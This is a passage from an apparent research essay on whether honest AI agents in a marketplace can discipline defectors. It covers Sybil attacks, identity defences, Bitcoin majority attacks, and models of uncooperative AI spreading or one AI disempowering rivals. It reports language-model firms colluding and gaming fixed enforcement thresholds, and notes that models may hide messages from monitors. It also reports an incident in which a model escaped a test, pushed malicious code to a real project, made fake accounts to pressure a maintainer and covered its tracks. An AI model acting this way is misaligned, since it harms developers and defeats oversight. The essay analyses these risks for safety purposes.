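| Markets with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Markets with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Concentration above the competitive level | 49% | 42% | 18% |

The written ban made little difference overall. Grok's average score fell from 3.20 to 2.40, but GPT-5 Mini's rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Sanctions lowered the score in all six pairings.

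The sanctions followed a ladder that both firms could read in advance. A program with fixed thresholds checked the public figures for signs such as one firm dominating a product. A firm received a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and finally 100% of its profit for the round, with a minimum of $200, and as a last resort a suspension. It could earn credits against its penalties once the market had recovered for two rounds. The design aims to satisfy the condition

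pS ≥ Δπ

where p is the chance that collusion leads to a penalty, S is the expected size of the penalty, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. If collusion is worth $100 and the program catches it a quarter of the time, the penalty has to be at least $400.

The threat of punishment was seldom enough by itself. The program took action in 81 of the 90 markets, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. In those 81 markets, the first sanction took effect around the fifth round on average. The results are therefore better evidence for steady enforcement than for the threat alone.

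The scores probably also overstate how well the sanctions worked. The program penalised firms for concentration and specialisation, and the scale measured those same two things, so a firm that learned to stay just below the thresholds would score well whether or not it had stopped colluding. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that firms might game fixed thresholds.

A divided market does not always hurt buyers. In Lin and colleagues' runs, one firm often produced about 80 units of a product and the other about 5. Under the game's price formula, those 85 units sell at $57.50 each. If the two firms had competed, they would have produced about 73 units between them and sold them at about $63.30 each. Buyers therefore paid less under the split, though a firm left alone with a product could later cut output and raise the price.

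Mixing models did not prevent collusion. Without rules, the mixed pairs averaged 3.22 and the same-model pairs 2.98. This weakens the hope that models from different companies will keep one another in check, but it doesn't refute Drexler. The market had only two firms, they played many rounds, and each could see what the other had done. He lists all three as conditions that make collusion easier. The diversity he describes also includes opposed roles, and this market had no auditor or critic.

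Monitoring public figures has another limit. Pierucci and colleagues warn elsewhere that models may be able to hide messages to one another in output that looks ordinary to a monitor.

The experiment can't show that a majority can police a minority, because both firms colluded and an outside program enforced the rules. But the 100 agents could run a similar program themselves. The program applies fixed arithmetic to public data, so every honest agent would get the same answer and could spot a bribed agent that reported a different one. The agents would then need to vote only on the rules, not on each case, so a briber would have fewer votes to buy. They would still have to collect the fines and enforce the suspensions, and a suspension does little to a firm that can return the next day under a new name.

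## When defectors copy themselves

A firm that can return under a new name can also use many names at once, and so vote many times. A Sybil identity is one of several that a single actor presents as separate participants. Using them to gain influence or dodge penalties is a Sybil attack.

Suppose an account in the marketplace costs $1 and each of the 70 honest agents has one. With four extra accounts, the 30 defectors hold 34 of 104, which is still under a third. A fifth gives them 35 of 105, and the Byzantine guarantee fails. Ruling out conflicting verdicts would then take a quorum of 71, which the 70 honest agents can't reach on their own. With 41 extra accounts, the defectors hold 71 of 141 and win any majority vote. If the market still removes an agent on 51 votes, they need only 21 extra accounts to expel anyone.

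Forty-one accounts cost $41, less than half of what agent 12 alone earns in a month by cheating. The defectors haven't bribed or misled anyone, and all 70 honest agents still follow the norm.

### Fake accounts in practice

On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that became famous in early 2026, anyone could register millions of agents with a simple program. The site could not check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the site had 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. By the first week of February, the site's own count had passed 1.6 million, Fortune (2026) reported. Wiz, a security company, also found the site's database open to anyone. It held every agent's login token, so an intruder could have posted as any of them without registering an account.

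A high average number of agents per owner doesn't distort a vote by itself. If all 100 owners in the example ran 88 agents each, the defectors would still hold 30% of the accounts. If only the 30 defecting owners ran 88 each and the other 70 ran one each, the defectors would hold 2,640 of 2,710 accounts, or 97%. Moltbook put no limit on how many agents a person could run, so its ratio is evidence that such counts grow easily, not that anyone attacked the site.

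An AI model has since made fake accounts on its own initiative. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing whether models could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In the worst run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went outside the simulation and tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the model then researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered switching to a new identity. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model got past GitHub's sign-up checks using the anonymity network Tor and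 a proxy service.

The maintainer refused the code, and AISI (2026) wrote in its October follow-up that the incident caused no real-world harm. The fake supporters failed because one person made the decision and looked at the code. A project that accepted any change with enough approvals would have counted theirs.

AISI ran the test under unusual conditions, with internet access switched on and the model's cyber safeguards switched off. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the task look impossible within the rules. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. The fake accounts come from the most serious of these. The faulty instructions can't fully explain the model's behaviour, because AISI found that it also broke out of the task in some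 runs where it had what it needed to solve it properly. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the scenario in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar results.

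The August report describes an agent that left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing the accounts it had created, and later agents found and used those accounts. This matters especially for a market full of copies, because agents that were running separately ended up sharing the same false names.

### Why strangers can't prove they are distinct

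Douceur, a researcher at Microsoft, introduced the term "Sybil attack" in his 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*. He asked how a computer on a network could tell whether two unfamiliar identities belonged to different participants. He assumed conditions that favor the defenders, in which every message reaches everyone within a known time and participants can use cryptography to sign messages and keep them private.

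Signatures don't solve this problem. A secret key stops others from impersonating its holder, but the holder can generate a thousand keys and sign with each, so the 41 extra accounts would all have valid signatures.

Without a trusted authority, an agent has two ways to judge a newcomer. It can test the newcomer itself, or it can rely on agents that it has already accepted. The only direct test is to set a task that one participant couldn't do alone. Agent 40 might send every account a different puzzle that takes an ordinary computer ten minutes to solve, and accept those that answer in time. This has two weaknesses:

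- **Unequal resources.** A defector with 50 times the computing power of the weakest honest agent can solve 50 puzzles in the ten minutes, so it can pass as 50 agents. If agent 40 makes the puzzles harder to stop this, it shuts out the weakest honest agents.
- **Tests at different times.** If agent 40 tests newcomers one after another, a single ordinary computer can solve a puzzle, take a new name and solve the next. It could pass as 144 agents in a day.

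Storage is a partial exception to the second weakness. Agent 40 can give each account a large block of random data to keep, and ask for pieces of it at unpredictable times for as long as the account exists. One disk can't hold two blocks, so an actor using one disk for two accounts would eventually fail. But the test works only if the block fills most of each participant's storage, which leaves little room for useful data unless the block itself contains some.

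Relying on existing agents to vouch for newcomers makes matters worse. If a newcomer needs ten of them to vouch for it, the 30 defectors can admit as many false identities as they like. Raising the requirement to 31 fails if even one defector has twice the minimum computing power, because it can pass the puzzle test under two identities. The defectors then have 31 identities, which can admit any number of others. The requirement can't go above 70, because defectors may refuse to vouch for honest newcomers. Even at 70, the defectors get through if each has three times the minimum computing power, since they can then present 90 identities.

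Timing also matters for vouching. If ten vouchers are enough and the 70 honest agents run their tests at different times, one ordinary computer can show a different name to each group of ten and get seven identities.

Douceur concluded that a system without an authority needs participants to have nearly equal resources, everyone to test every identity at the same time, and each new identity to have more vouchers than there are faulty participants. He thought these conditions unrealistic in any large system. His conclusion does not settle how much damage follows when they nearly hold. If all the tests are simultaneous and no defector has more than three times the minimum resources, each defector can present at most three identities. Under Douceur's rule, a system that tolerates a fraction φ of faulty identities tolerates only a fraction φ/g of faulty participants, where g is the number of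 identities each can present. If g is 3, the limit of one third falls to one ninth, or 11 agents in 100. That may be acceptable in a small market of similar firms, but agents on the open internet range from a program on a laptop to one with a data centre behind it.

### A false name and a running copy

A false name adds a vote but no capacity to work, since fifty accounts may all belong to one program that can do one job at a time. A running copy of an AI agent adds a vote and can also translate documents, check code and earn money. People often use the word "Sybil" for both, although they require different defences.

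Suppose a buyer sends each of 50 accounts a different job due in an hour. If one program is behind all 50 names, it will miss most of the deadlines, but 50 copies of the program will finish on time. Douceur's tests also measure capacity, so false names that share one program fail them and working copies pass, even if one owner controls every copy.

For some purposes that is the right result. A buyer that needs 50 translations doesn't need to care who owns the translators. But Douceur wanted distinct participants because many systems protect themselves by giving the same task to several machines and comparing the answers. If a buyer sends its code to three sellers and all three are copies under one dishonest owner, it can receive three matching fake reports. The copies can do as much work as three separate sellers, but their agreement is no better evidence than a single report. Even copies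 with different, honest owners would make many of the same mistakes.

A defence that makes each identity do useful work will deter false names more than copies. A false name earns nothing, so any fee or chore attached to it is a loss, whereas a copy can earn enough to support itself. For example, it can sell real translations for six months, cover its computing costs from the income and build up a clean record, then side with the defectors in an important vote.

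An owner can mix the two. Providers usually charge for the text a language model processes, so an idle agent costs little. An owner could keep 50 accounts and run 50 copies only during a ten-minute test. Unannounced tests spread over months would cost both the owner and the honest agents more.

False names are least useful in a boycott. Fifty false buyers that never bought anything have no trade to withdraw, so they can't ruin an honest seller by boycotting it. They can still make false pledges, which is one reason to count actual purchases rather than pledges.

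### What should count as one agent?

A market could stop both kinds of inflation if it had a clear unit to count. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability, considers counting by model, by running instance or by goals. It favours a psychological test, in which an agent is a coherent bundle of beliefs and desires, but concedes that people must infer these from behaviour because they can't read them from a model's weights.

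The table uses the example of a firm that runs 1,000 copies of one model, each buying and selling for a different client. It shows how many votes the copies would have under each rule, and how a dishonest firm could get more.

| What the market counts | Votes for the 1,000 copies | How to get more |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 1,000 | Register more accounts |
| Running copies | 1,000 | Start extra copies just before a vote |
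| Models | 1, shared with every other user of the model | Retrain the model slightly and give it a new name |
| Sets of goals | Between 1 and 1,000 | Have copies act differently on purpose |
| Firms that run agents | 1 | Set up shell companies |
| Clients | 1,000 | Invent clients |

A dishonest firm can inflate every count in the table, but some are much harder to inflate than others. Opening an account may take a second, whereas forming a company takes paperwork and perhaps a bank account. The rules also differ in whom they treat unfairly. Counting models would give rival businesses a single vote between them if they rent the same model. Counting firms would give one firm's 1,000 clients, whose interests conflict, the same combined say as a shop with one agent.

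The market can count votes differently for different questions. A vote on whether agent 12 faked a security check is valuable only if the voters judge independently. The firm wrote the instructions for all 1,000 copies and can change them in a minute, so it makes sense to give the firm one vote. A vote on next year's fees is about interests, so the clients have a better claim to 1,000 votes, provided someone has verified that they exist.

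Choosing the right penalty requires knowing whether the client or the firm caused the breach. If copy 600 fakes a check because its client told it to, banning that client is enough, and banning the firm would punish 999 clients who did nothing. But if the fault is in the firm's own instructions, the other copies are likely to do the same, and banning one copy achieves almost nothing.

Copying also raises the question of who inherits a reputation. If agent 12 has a good record and makes 50 copies of itself, each copy can claim to be the original, and *How to Count AIs* finds no easy way to decide which one is. The safe rule for a market is that copies either start with no record or share a single one. Otherwise an agent could multiply its earned trust by copying itself. Updates create the opposite problem, since an agent can keep its name while its owner replaces all the software behind it.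 *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) points out that classic reputation systems assume fairly stable identities and don't deal directly with replaced code.

### Tying agents to people and firms

The defences below all try to make extra votes expensive or useless.

| Defence | What it assumes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Certified identity | An authority that gives each participant exactly one identity | Power for the authority, delay for newcomers |
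| Personhood credentials | Reliable issuers, and people who don't lend or sell | Enrolment for every person, no direct place for companies |
| Identifier tied to an owner | A provable link between agent, code and owner | Less privacy, liability for agents the owner can't watch |
| Trust network | Trustworthy starting members and careful ratings | Little influence for honest newcomers |
| Proof of work or stake | Defectors hold a limited share of the resource | Electricity, or money that agents can't use |

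Certification is the only method that could stop a Sybil attack completely. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* found that about half of the papers it reviewed either proposed certification or stated the problem without solving it. The survey adds that the certifying authority must ensure each participant gets only one certificate, and that Douceur offers no method for this.

Some systems implicitly depend on an authority. For example, a market that allows one account per internet address relies on the organisations that assign addresses. Douceur warned that a technical change elsewhere can remove this protection unnoticed, giving as an example the privacy features in a new version of the internet's addressing system.

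A marketplace operator can certify its own users, but because it decides who gets a vote, it could also admit 41 allies. On the open internet there may be no operator. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, written by the Gradient Institute for the Australian government, observes that no central party there has the authority to require every agent to use an issued identity. Participation is voluntary, so some agents will always be outside the scheme.

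In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) propose that a trusted issuer, such as a government, give each person at most one credential. The holder can then prove to a website that they are a real person while staying anonymous. The marketplace could let each credential register one voting agent and ban the credential if the agent cheated. But if there are several issuers, a person may collect a credential from each.

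The credentials limit how many people can vote, but they don't show who gives an agent its orders. If people will lend their credentials for $2 each, the defectors can get 41 for $82, which is still less than agent 12's monthly gain. Companies also need separate treatment, because the firm with 1,000 clients isn't a person and its clients may be businesses too.

An identifier tied to a responsible owner suits companies better. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) calls an agent created by another agent a "replicant", and calls an agent and all the agents acting under authority derived from it a "collection". If the market gives each collection one vote and requires one deposit from it, agent 12 gains no votes by making 50 copies, and a ban on its owner removes all 51 agents. Agent 12 would then need 41 apparently separate owners to get the 41 extra votes. If a shell company costs $100 to set up,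 the cost of a majority rises from $41 to $4,100.

This defence makes the owner answer for every copy, but *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that even a single agent working at machine speed exceeds what one person can supervise. An agent can also hand part of a job to someone else's agent, and responsibility then depends on whether anyone authorised the handover. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* finds that researchers haven't yet fully solved how to verifiably link a user, an agent's code and the person responsible. Without that link, a defector could register its agents under a stranger's name and leave the stranger liable for what they do.

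### Letting newcomers earn their influence

A trust network admits anyone but gives strangers little influence. In *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a design for knowledge bases that agents maintain together, every new identity starts with a minimum weight. It can gain more by making contributions that pass review or by earning the trust of established agents. This trust spreads from a few "seed" agents that the designers chose at the start, so fifty fake accounts that praise one another gain none of it until a trusted agent endorses one of them.

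Suppose each of the original 100 agents has a weight of 1 and each new account has 0.01. The defectors now need 500 extra accounts to reach a third of the total weight, and just over 4,000 for a majority. At $1 an account, a majority would cost them just over $4,000, but if accounts are free, a program could create that many in a few minutes. *Deliberative Curation* acknowledges that thousands of cheap agents could outweigh the established ones, so it also calls for other measures, such as limits on the rate of registration.

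Making the starting weight smaller would raise the number further, but honest newcomers would have to wait longer to gain influence. A patient owner could also have its copies earn higher weights by doing real work. According to *Deliberative Curation*, the work required rises in proportion to the number of identities. That is a strong deterrent when the work is unpaid, but a much weaker one in a market where each copy earns money as it builds its reputation.

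The way a network ranks agents also matters. *Internet 3.0* (2025) simulated a directory that ranks agents, including a clique of five to ten that mostly called one another. Ranking agents by how often others used them gave the clique more prominence than any other method tested. A ranking that also considered performance, and penalised delay, expense and risk, gave it much less, partly because the clique's members were slightly slower and riskier than average. Copies of a good model run by a dishonest owner would be harder to demote.

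### Agreement when nobody knows who is taking part

Proof of stake weights votes by deposits, and proof of work weights them by computing power, so the number of identities doesn't matter in either system. Under proof of stake, the defectors' $3,000 in deposits carries the same voting power whether they split it across 30 accounts or 30,000. Copies help only if they bring in more money or machines. A rich defector still starts with an advantage.

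*Permissionless Consensus* (Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2023) works out what such systems can guarantee. It separates the Sybil problem from two others that open networks face: nobody knows in advance who will take part, and participants can come and go without notice. The table shows the share of the resource, such as stake, that defectors can hold while agreement remains possible.

| What the protocol can know about its participants | Known maximum delay | Uncertain delays |
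|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Under half, with a small chance of failure | No guarantee |
| A list of registered identities, some of them offline | Under half, with a small chance of failure | No guarantee |
| A list of registered identities, with all honest ones online | Under half | Under a third |

There is no guarantee even if there are no defectors. When honest agents can come and go, an agent that falls silent may have left the market, or its messages may just be slow. The others may wait forever if they wait for it, and may reach opposite verdicts if they go ahead, as in the earlier case of two groups separated by slow messages.

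Random choices also matter when a protocol has no information about its participants. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden proved that without them, no such protocol can guarantee that it will ever finish, even if messages travel quickly and defectors hold only a tiny share of the resource and do nothing worse than delay messages or crash. Bitcoin avoids this result because its puzzle makes the choice of who adds the next block partly random, and its users accept a small risk of error.

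In the bottom row, the limit is again one third, measured in stake instead of agents. It is also the only row in which the agents can reliably prove who was to blame after two conflicting verdicts. Because language-model agents have such uncertain delays, the marketplace needs the conditions in that row: it must register voters, take a deposit from each, and require them to stay online. An agent that stays only for one sale could still trade there, but it couldn't vote.

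## When defectors hold more of the resources

When votes follow deposits or computing power, a defector gains nothing by using false names. But the honest side then needs most of the resources instead of most of the agents, and in the earlier example the 30 defectors held 59% of the deposits. Nakamoto's *Bitcoin*, the 2008 paper that introduced the currency, described its voting rule as "one-CPU-one-vote". That description fit when people mined on ordinary computers, but miners now use machines built only for mining, and a company with a warehouse full of them has thousands of votes.

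### Rewriting the record with 30% of the power

Suppose the marketplace keeps its record of payments the way Bitcoin does, and the 30 defectors have 30% of the computing power. Agent 12 pays $500 to agent 40 for a dataset, and agent 40 hands it over once the payment is in the record. Meanwhile, the defectors have been building a hidden branch of the record in which agent 12 sent the $500 to itself. If their branch becomes the longer one, everyone adopts it, and agent 40 has lost both the dataset and the money. This attack, called double-spending, uses a hidden branch as selfish mining does, but its aim is to take back a payment.

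Let q be the attackers' share of the computing power and p the honest share. Nakamoto showed that attackers who are z blocks behind will ever catch up with probability

(q/p)^z if q < p, and 1 otherwise.

With 30% of the power and five blocks to make up, the defectors succeed with probability (0.3/0.7)^5, or 1.4%.

Agent 40 can't rely on that figure, because it doesn't know how far behind the defectors are. By the time five blocks have followed its payment, the defectors have found about two of their own on average, and possibly more. Nakamoto allowed for this and put their chance of catching up at 17.7% if agent 40 waits for five blocks and 4.2% if it waits for ten. These figures are a little low, because Nakamoto assumed that the honest miners' blocks had taken exactly the average time. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco's (2017) exact formula gives 19.8% and 6.5%. In both calculations the risk shrinks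 quickly as the seller waits for more blocks, so a patient seller is fairly safe from a minority.

Waiting longer doesn't protect against defectors who hold a majority of the computing power. If they have 55% of it and start five blocks behind, they are certain to overtake the honest branch eventually. This takes an average of 60 more blocks, counting both branches, or about ten hours at Bitcoin's usual pace.

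Even with a majority, Nakamoto pointed out, defectors can't invent money or spend coins without the owner's signature, because honest participants reject any block that breaks the rules. This protection is weaker in a market where participants also vote on guilt, as the table shows.

| What a majority might try | Payment record only | Market that also votes on guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Take back its own payments | Possible | Possible |
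| Keep other agents' payments or complaints out of the record | Possible | Possible |
| Take an honest agent's money | Impossible without its signature | Possible, by convicting it and confiscating its deposit |
| Change the rules | Honest participants can refuse | Possible if the rules are put to a vote |

Bitcoin withstands a hostile majority better than most institutions would because its voters decide only which valid payments came first. If a market's voters must judge security checks, they have far more discretion, and a hostile majority could use all of it.

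### Majorities that have existed

In mid-2014, a mining pool called GHash.io briefly passed half of Bitcoin's computing power. Bitcoin had no procedure for removing it. The price of a bitcoin fell from $633 to $600, and a prominent developer sold half of his holdings. The other users had some leverage, because a pool depends on miners who can take their machines elsewhere, but they obtained only a promise that the pool would stay below 40% in future.

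Smaller currencies have fared worse. In May 2018, attackers with a majority of the computing power behind Bitcoin Gold double-spent about $18 million. Ethereum Classic suffered three majority attacks in August 2020. By one estimate, the first attacker rented computing power for about $192,000 and double-spent $5.6 million. Suitable equipment was easy to rent because Ethereum Classic used much the same mining method as the far larger Ethereum. An honest majority among the machines working on a small record is weak evidence that the record is safe if a much larger number of machines could join for a few hours.

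### What it costs to keep the majority honest

Nakamoto expected a greedy attacker with a majority to find honest mining more profitable than fraud. The economist Eric Budish doubts this, and *Trust at Scale* (Budish 2024) presents his argument in three steps.

The first concerns honest miners. Anyone may join, so miners keep adding machines until their costs use up their pay. If N machines each cost c dollars an hour to run and the system pays P dollars an hour in total, then

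Nc = P.

The second step concerns the attacker, who needs more power than all the honest miners together, say A times as much (with A above 1), for t hours. If the attack would gain V dollars, it is unprofitable only when

ANct > V.

Combining the two gives

P > V / (At).

Suppose the marketplace pays $1,000 an hour to whoever maintains its record, and an attack takes 1.2 times the honest maintainers' power for five hours. The attacker spends $6,000, so the record is safe only while nobody can steal more than that by rewriting it. If agents start making larger deals and an attacker could steal $6 million, the marketplace has to pay $1 million an hour, whether or not anyone attacks.

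The $6,000 may even be too high, because an attacker whose branch wins also collects the rewards for the blocks in it. Budish proves that the net cost falls to zero if the attacker's machines are as efficient as everyone else's, the puzzle gets no harder during the attack and the currency keeps its value. He doesn't think this case is realistic, but it shows how much of the attacker's expense the rewards could offset.

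Budish compares Bitcoin with a bank whose only defence is its guards. An ordinary bank needs few guards because robbers also risk arrest and prison. One police force can protect many banks, and the threat of prison deters people who are never tried. Without that threat, the number of guards has to grow in proportion to the amount there is to steal. Bitcoin paid its miners, who are the guards in this comparison, about $36 million a day in the years before the paper. Budish calculates that in some scenarios where such systems became central to the world's finances, their security would cost more than the world's output.

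One possible reason nobody has brought Bitcoin down is that an attacker might lose the value of its machines as well as its running costs. If an attack destroyed confidence in the currency, equipment that can only mine bitcoins would become nearly worthless. Budish estimates that this raises the cost of an attack by three to four orders of magnitude. The drawback is that this protection relies on the attack ruining the currency for everyone. Users could also respond by changing the puzzle that miners solve, which would make the attacker's machines worthless, but Budish and colleagues note that honest miners' machines would become worthless too.

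AI agents would lack even this protection if their votes depended on general computing power. The chips that run language models have many other uses, so an attacker could take over the record and then use the same chips for ordinary work, such as selling translations. Deposits offer better protection because a market can confiscate them, within the limits described earlier. Budish thinks that beyond those limits, only something outside the system, such as the law, can punish attackers.

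Repeated trade is a cheaper deterrent. Suppose an honest seller earns $50 a month and values each month's income 1% less than the previous month's. Its income from this month onward is then worth $5,000 today, so a one-off fraud that ends its trading is worthwhile only if it brings in more than that. Nobody has to pay the seller $5,000 an hour to stay honest. But the other agents have to notice the fraud and stop trading with the seller, which brings back the problem of who will bear the cost of a boycott.

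### A small advantage that compounds

So far the defectors' share has stood still. Suppose instead that they start with 30% of the resources and grow 5% faster than the rest in each period, because they reinvest what they save by cheating. After t periods their share is

30 × 1.05^t / (30 × 1.05^t + 70).

The defectors' share of the resources passes one third in the 4th period and one half in the 18th. There are still 70 honest agents and 30 defectors, and no agent has changed sides, bought a vote or registered a false name. The table shows when the defectors pass each threshold for other growth advantages.

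| Defectors' growth advantage per period | Pass one third | Pass one half | Pass two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16th | 86th | 155th |
| 5% | 4th | 18th | 32nd |
| 10% | 2nd | 9th | 17th |
| 20% | 1st | 5th | 9th |

The one-third limit is the first that defectors exceed, and they exceed it soon because 30% was so close to it. If their share is measured only once, while it is still under this Byzantine threshold, the market could lose the guarantee within a few periods without anyone noticing.

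If penalties make defectors grow 5% slower than the honest agents, the defectors' share falls to about 15% by the 18th period. Enforcement therefore matters most early on, while the honest agents still have the votes to impose penalties. If the defectors keep growing faster instead, they can vote the penalties away after the 18th period.

Voting rewards alone needn't widen the gap in resources. If a market pays every agent 2% on its deposit and they all reinvest it, each agent's share stays the same. To grow faster than the others, an agent needs some other advantage, such as unpunished fraud, better models or a willingness to save more.

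### Would defectors grow faster?

One argument suggests that defectors would not gain a lasting advantage. It draws on a proof that in certain board games, the first player can use any winning strategy the second player might have. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Christiano applied this idea to competition between people and AI systems with other goals. The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, people with similar resources could use an analogous one to gain about as much "flexible influence", meaning power and wealth they can later use however they choose. If this holds, a group that starts with 70% of the resources should expect to keep about 70%.

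Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, meant this as a premise to reason from, and he listed many ways it could fail. For instance, an AI could threaten to kill people, a strategy that is hard for people to copy if they want everyone to survive. If nobody knows how to build AI that serves its owners, people can't match an unaligned AI's thinking by using AI of their own. Christiano added in the comments that some people may hand their resources to an AI that merely seemed like a good idea at the time.

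Christiano and Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about these questions, disagreed about another exception. Many people care less about the distant future than an AI might. Christiano thought this could give unaligned AI a one-time advantage without changing how the competition then proceeds. Dai replied that people could lose much of the future's potential value even from a one-time advantage. In the marketplace, a one-time advantage matters much less than a recurring one. A single 5% gain raises the defectors' share of the resources from 30% to 31%, while a 5% gain in every period eventually gives them a majority.

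Honest agents in the marketplace can copy a defector's pricing, investments or choice of model, but they can't copy its fake security checks and remain honest. Agent 12 makes an extra $100 a month from these fake checks. Unless honest dealing brings in something comparable, such as better customers, a penalty has to take that $100 away.

Dan Hendrycks, who proposed the "Leviathan" of cooperating AIs described at the start, expects AIs that use the forbidden methods to win. He argues that natural selection will favor them, because AI systems will differ from one another, companies will copy the ones that do best, and each new generation will inherit much from the last. An AI told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught. The second may obey the law just as well most of the time, but it does better whenever breaking the law would help and nobody is looking. This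 can happen even if nobody wants selfish AI, as long as managers choose whatever earned the most last quarter. Hendrycks adds that the process could move very fast, because software can go through many generations in the time people need for one.

He does allow that coordination on an unprecedented scale could stop the competition. His example also depends on fines being smaller than profits. If agent 12 loses more in penalties than it gains by cheating, selection works against it, and companies will copy its honest rivals. So the two arguments disagree less about how growth works than about how much cheating will go unpunished. In a market like this one, I would look at how much cheats keep after penalties, including those nobody caught, though the gains of uncaught cheats are hard to observe.

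### Equal growth with a leak

Defectors can gain a larger share of resources without growing faster if some of the honest agents' resources keep moving to them. Suppose both sides grow at the same rate, but in each period 2% of the honest agents' resources end up serving the defectors, perhaps through faulty updates. The defectors' share then exceeds one third in the 3rd period and one half in the 17th, slightly sooner than with the 5% growth advantage.

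In 2026, EleutherAI, an AI research group, built a model around such a leak. The model divides the AI labour used to build new AI into two pools: cooperative labour, which tends to produce systems that help with oversight, and uncooperative labour, which tends to produce systems that resist it. It classifies labour by behaviour on each task, so a single AI can contribute to both pools.

The model assumes that the two pools reproduce equally well. EleutherAI's reasons are that new systems inherit a lot from old ones, whether cooperative or not, and that each side could copy the other's strategies, which is again Christiano's idea. The group regards Hendrycks's view that uncooperative AI would spread better as an open question. In the model, cooperative labour sometimes produces uncooperative systems by accident, but the reverse never happens. A process of finding and fixing misbehaviour works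 against these accidents.

The central estimate starts with 5% of AI labour uncooperative. At first, people do about five times as much development work as AI, and the leak and the repairs roughly balance. That balance fails as AI takes over the work. Leaving human labour aside, 1,000 units of AI labour would include 950 cooperative units and 50 uncooperative ones. About 6% of the cooperative labour, or 59 units, leaks, and the 50 uncooperative units reproduce themselves, for a total of 109. If repairs catch a little over a quarter of these, about 80 remain, or 8% of the new output. The next round starts with a larger uncooperative pool, which also works on evading detection, so the repairs catch less.

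The uncooperative share keeps rising until it settles near 25%. At that point, out of every 1,000 units, the 750 cooperative ones leak about 46 uncooperative units and the 250 uncooperative ones reproduce themselves, for a total of about 296. Repairs catch only about 19% of these, leaving about 240. Some of the caught labour is wasted, which reduces total output to roughly 960, so the uncooperative share stays at about 25%.

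The final level hardly depends on the starting share or on how careful the human developers are, because human work becomes a negligible part of the total. It depends heavily on the other settings, and the table shows the effect of changing them one at a time.

| Change to the central estimate | Uncooperative share in the long run |
|---|---|
| None | About 25% |
| AI labour leaks about half as much | Under 10% |
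| Uncooperative labour reproduces at least 30% less effectively | Under 10% |
| About three times as much monitoring | Under 10% |
| Developers fix known faults about six times as fast | Under 10% |
| Only a tenth of misbehaviour passes itself on | About 1.5% |
| Developers fix known faults more slowly | Can reach 100% |

When EleutherAI drew seven of the settings at random from ranges it considered plausible, the uncooperative share stayed below 10% in 35% of the runs. Fewer runs stayed below that level when the leak and the pool's ability to spread also varied over time, because a bad period can do lasting damage, while the benefits of a good one mostly fade.

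These results rest on assumptions, not on measurements of how AI systems will behave. EleutherAI inferred the leakage rate by assuming that today's misbehaviour is already in balance, and it assumed equal reproduction as a starting point because it lacked better evidence. It also treated all of today's misbehaviour as self-propagating, although most of it isn't. The 25% figure is in the range where the group trusts its model least, because a pool that large might fight back openly or alarm developers into spending more on safety.

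The most doubtful assumption for the majority argument is that repairs never hit cooperative labour by mistake. Ye and Steinhardt's markets removed many good agents along with the bad ones. In the model, a 95% majority with no growth disadvantage can still lose ground, but it can hold its position if it finds and corrects faults fast enough. Despite the doubtful assumption, I find that result more useful than the 25% figure.

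### Power outside the vote

A majority may also be unable to enforce its verdict, even if the vote is fair and the verdict is right. Suppose agent 12 owns the computers that the 70 honest agents rent. They vote, 70 to 30, to confiscate the defectors' deposits, worth $3,000. Agent 12 announces that it will switch off the computers if they go ahead. A day without them would cost each honest agent $100, or $7,000 in all. The honest agents would lose more than they could collect, so they will probably let the matter drop. Agent 12's power comes from owning the computers, which neither a count of agents nor a count of deposits would show.

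Outside power can also help the honest agents. If they can move to another provider within an hour, the threat is weak, and it is weaker still if a court will enforce the rental contract. Budish's bank is safe with few guards for the same reason. But the majority is then relying on the court, and a group of AI agents that no court could restrain would have to enforce its norms without one.

In the extreme case, one agent can overpower all the others before they are ready. The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein study this in a draft called "The Polarity Problem", which asks whether a future with superintelligent AI would have one dominant system or several. In the simplest model by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, the first AI to become powerful enough prepares an attack that would permanently disempower its rivals. It succeeds if

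attack time < lag time + defence time,

where the lag is how far the next AI is behind. Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare, the next AI is 15 days behind, and a defence takes three days. The defence is ready on day 18 and several AIs survive. If the lag is 60 days and the attack takes six, the first AI wins long before the second can respond. The number of weaker agents doesn't appear in the condition at all. Ninety-nine agents that are all two months behind are no safer than one.

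Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think attackers may well have the advantage, at least at first. If an attacker and a defender each find one flaw in the defender's software, they have probably found different flaws, so the attacker can still use its own after the defender repairs the other. With enough effort, though, the defender can find and repair nearly all the flaws. A majority's numbers help here, because 70 honest agents that share their repairs can search far more thoroughly than any of them could alone.

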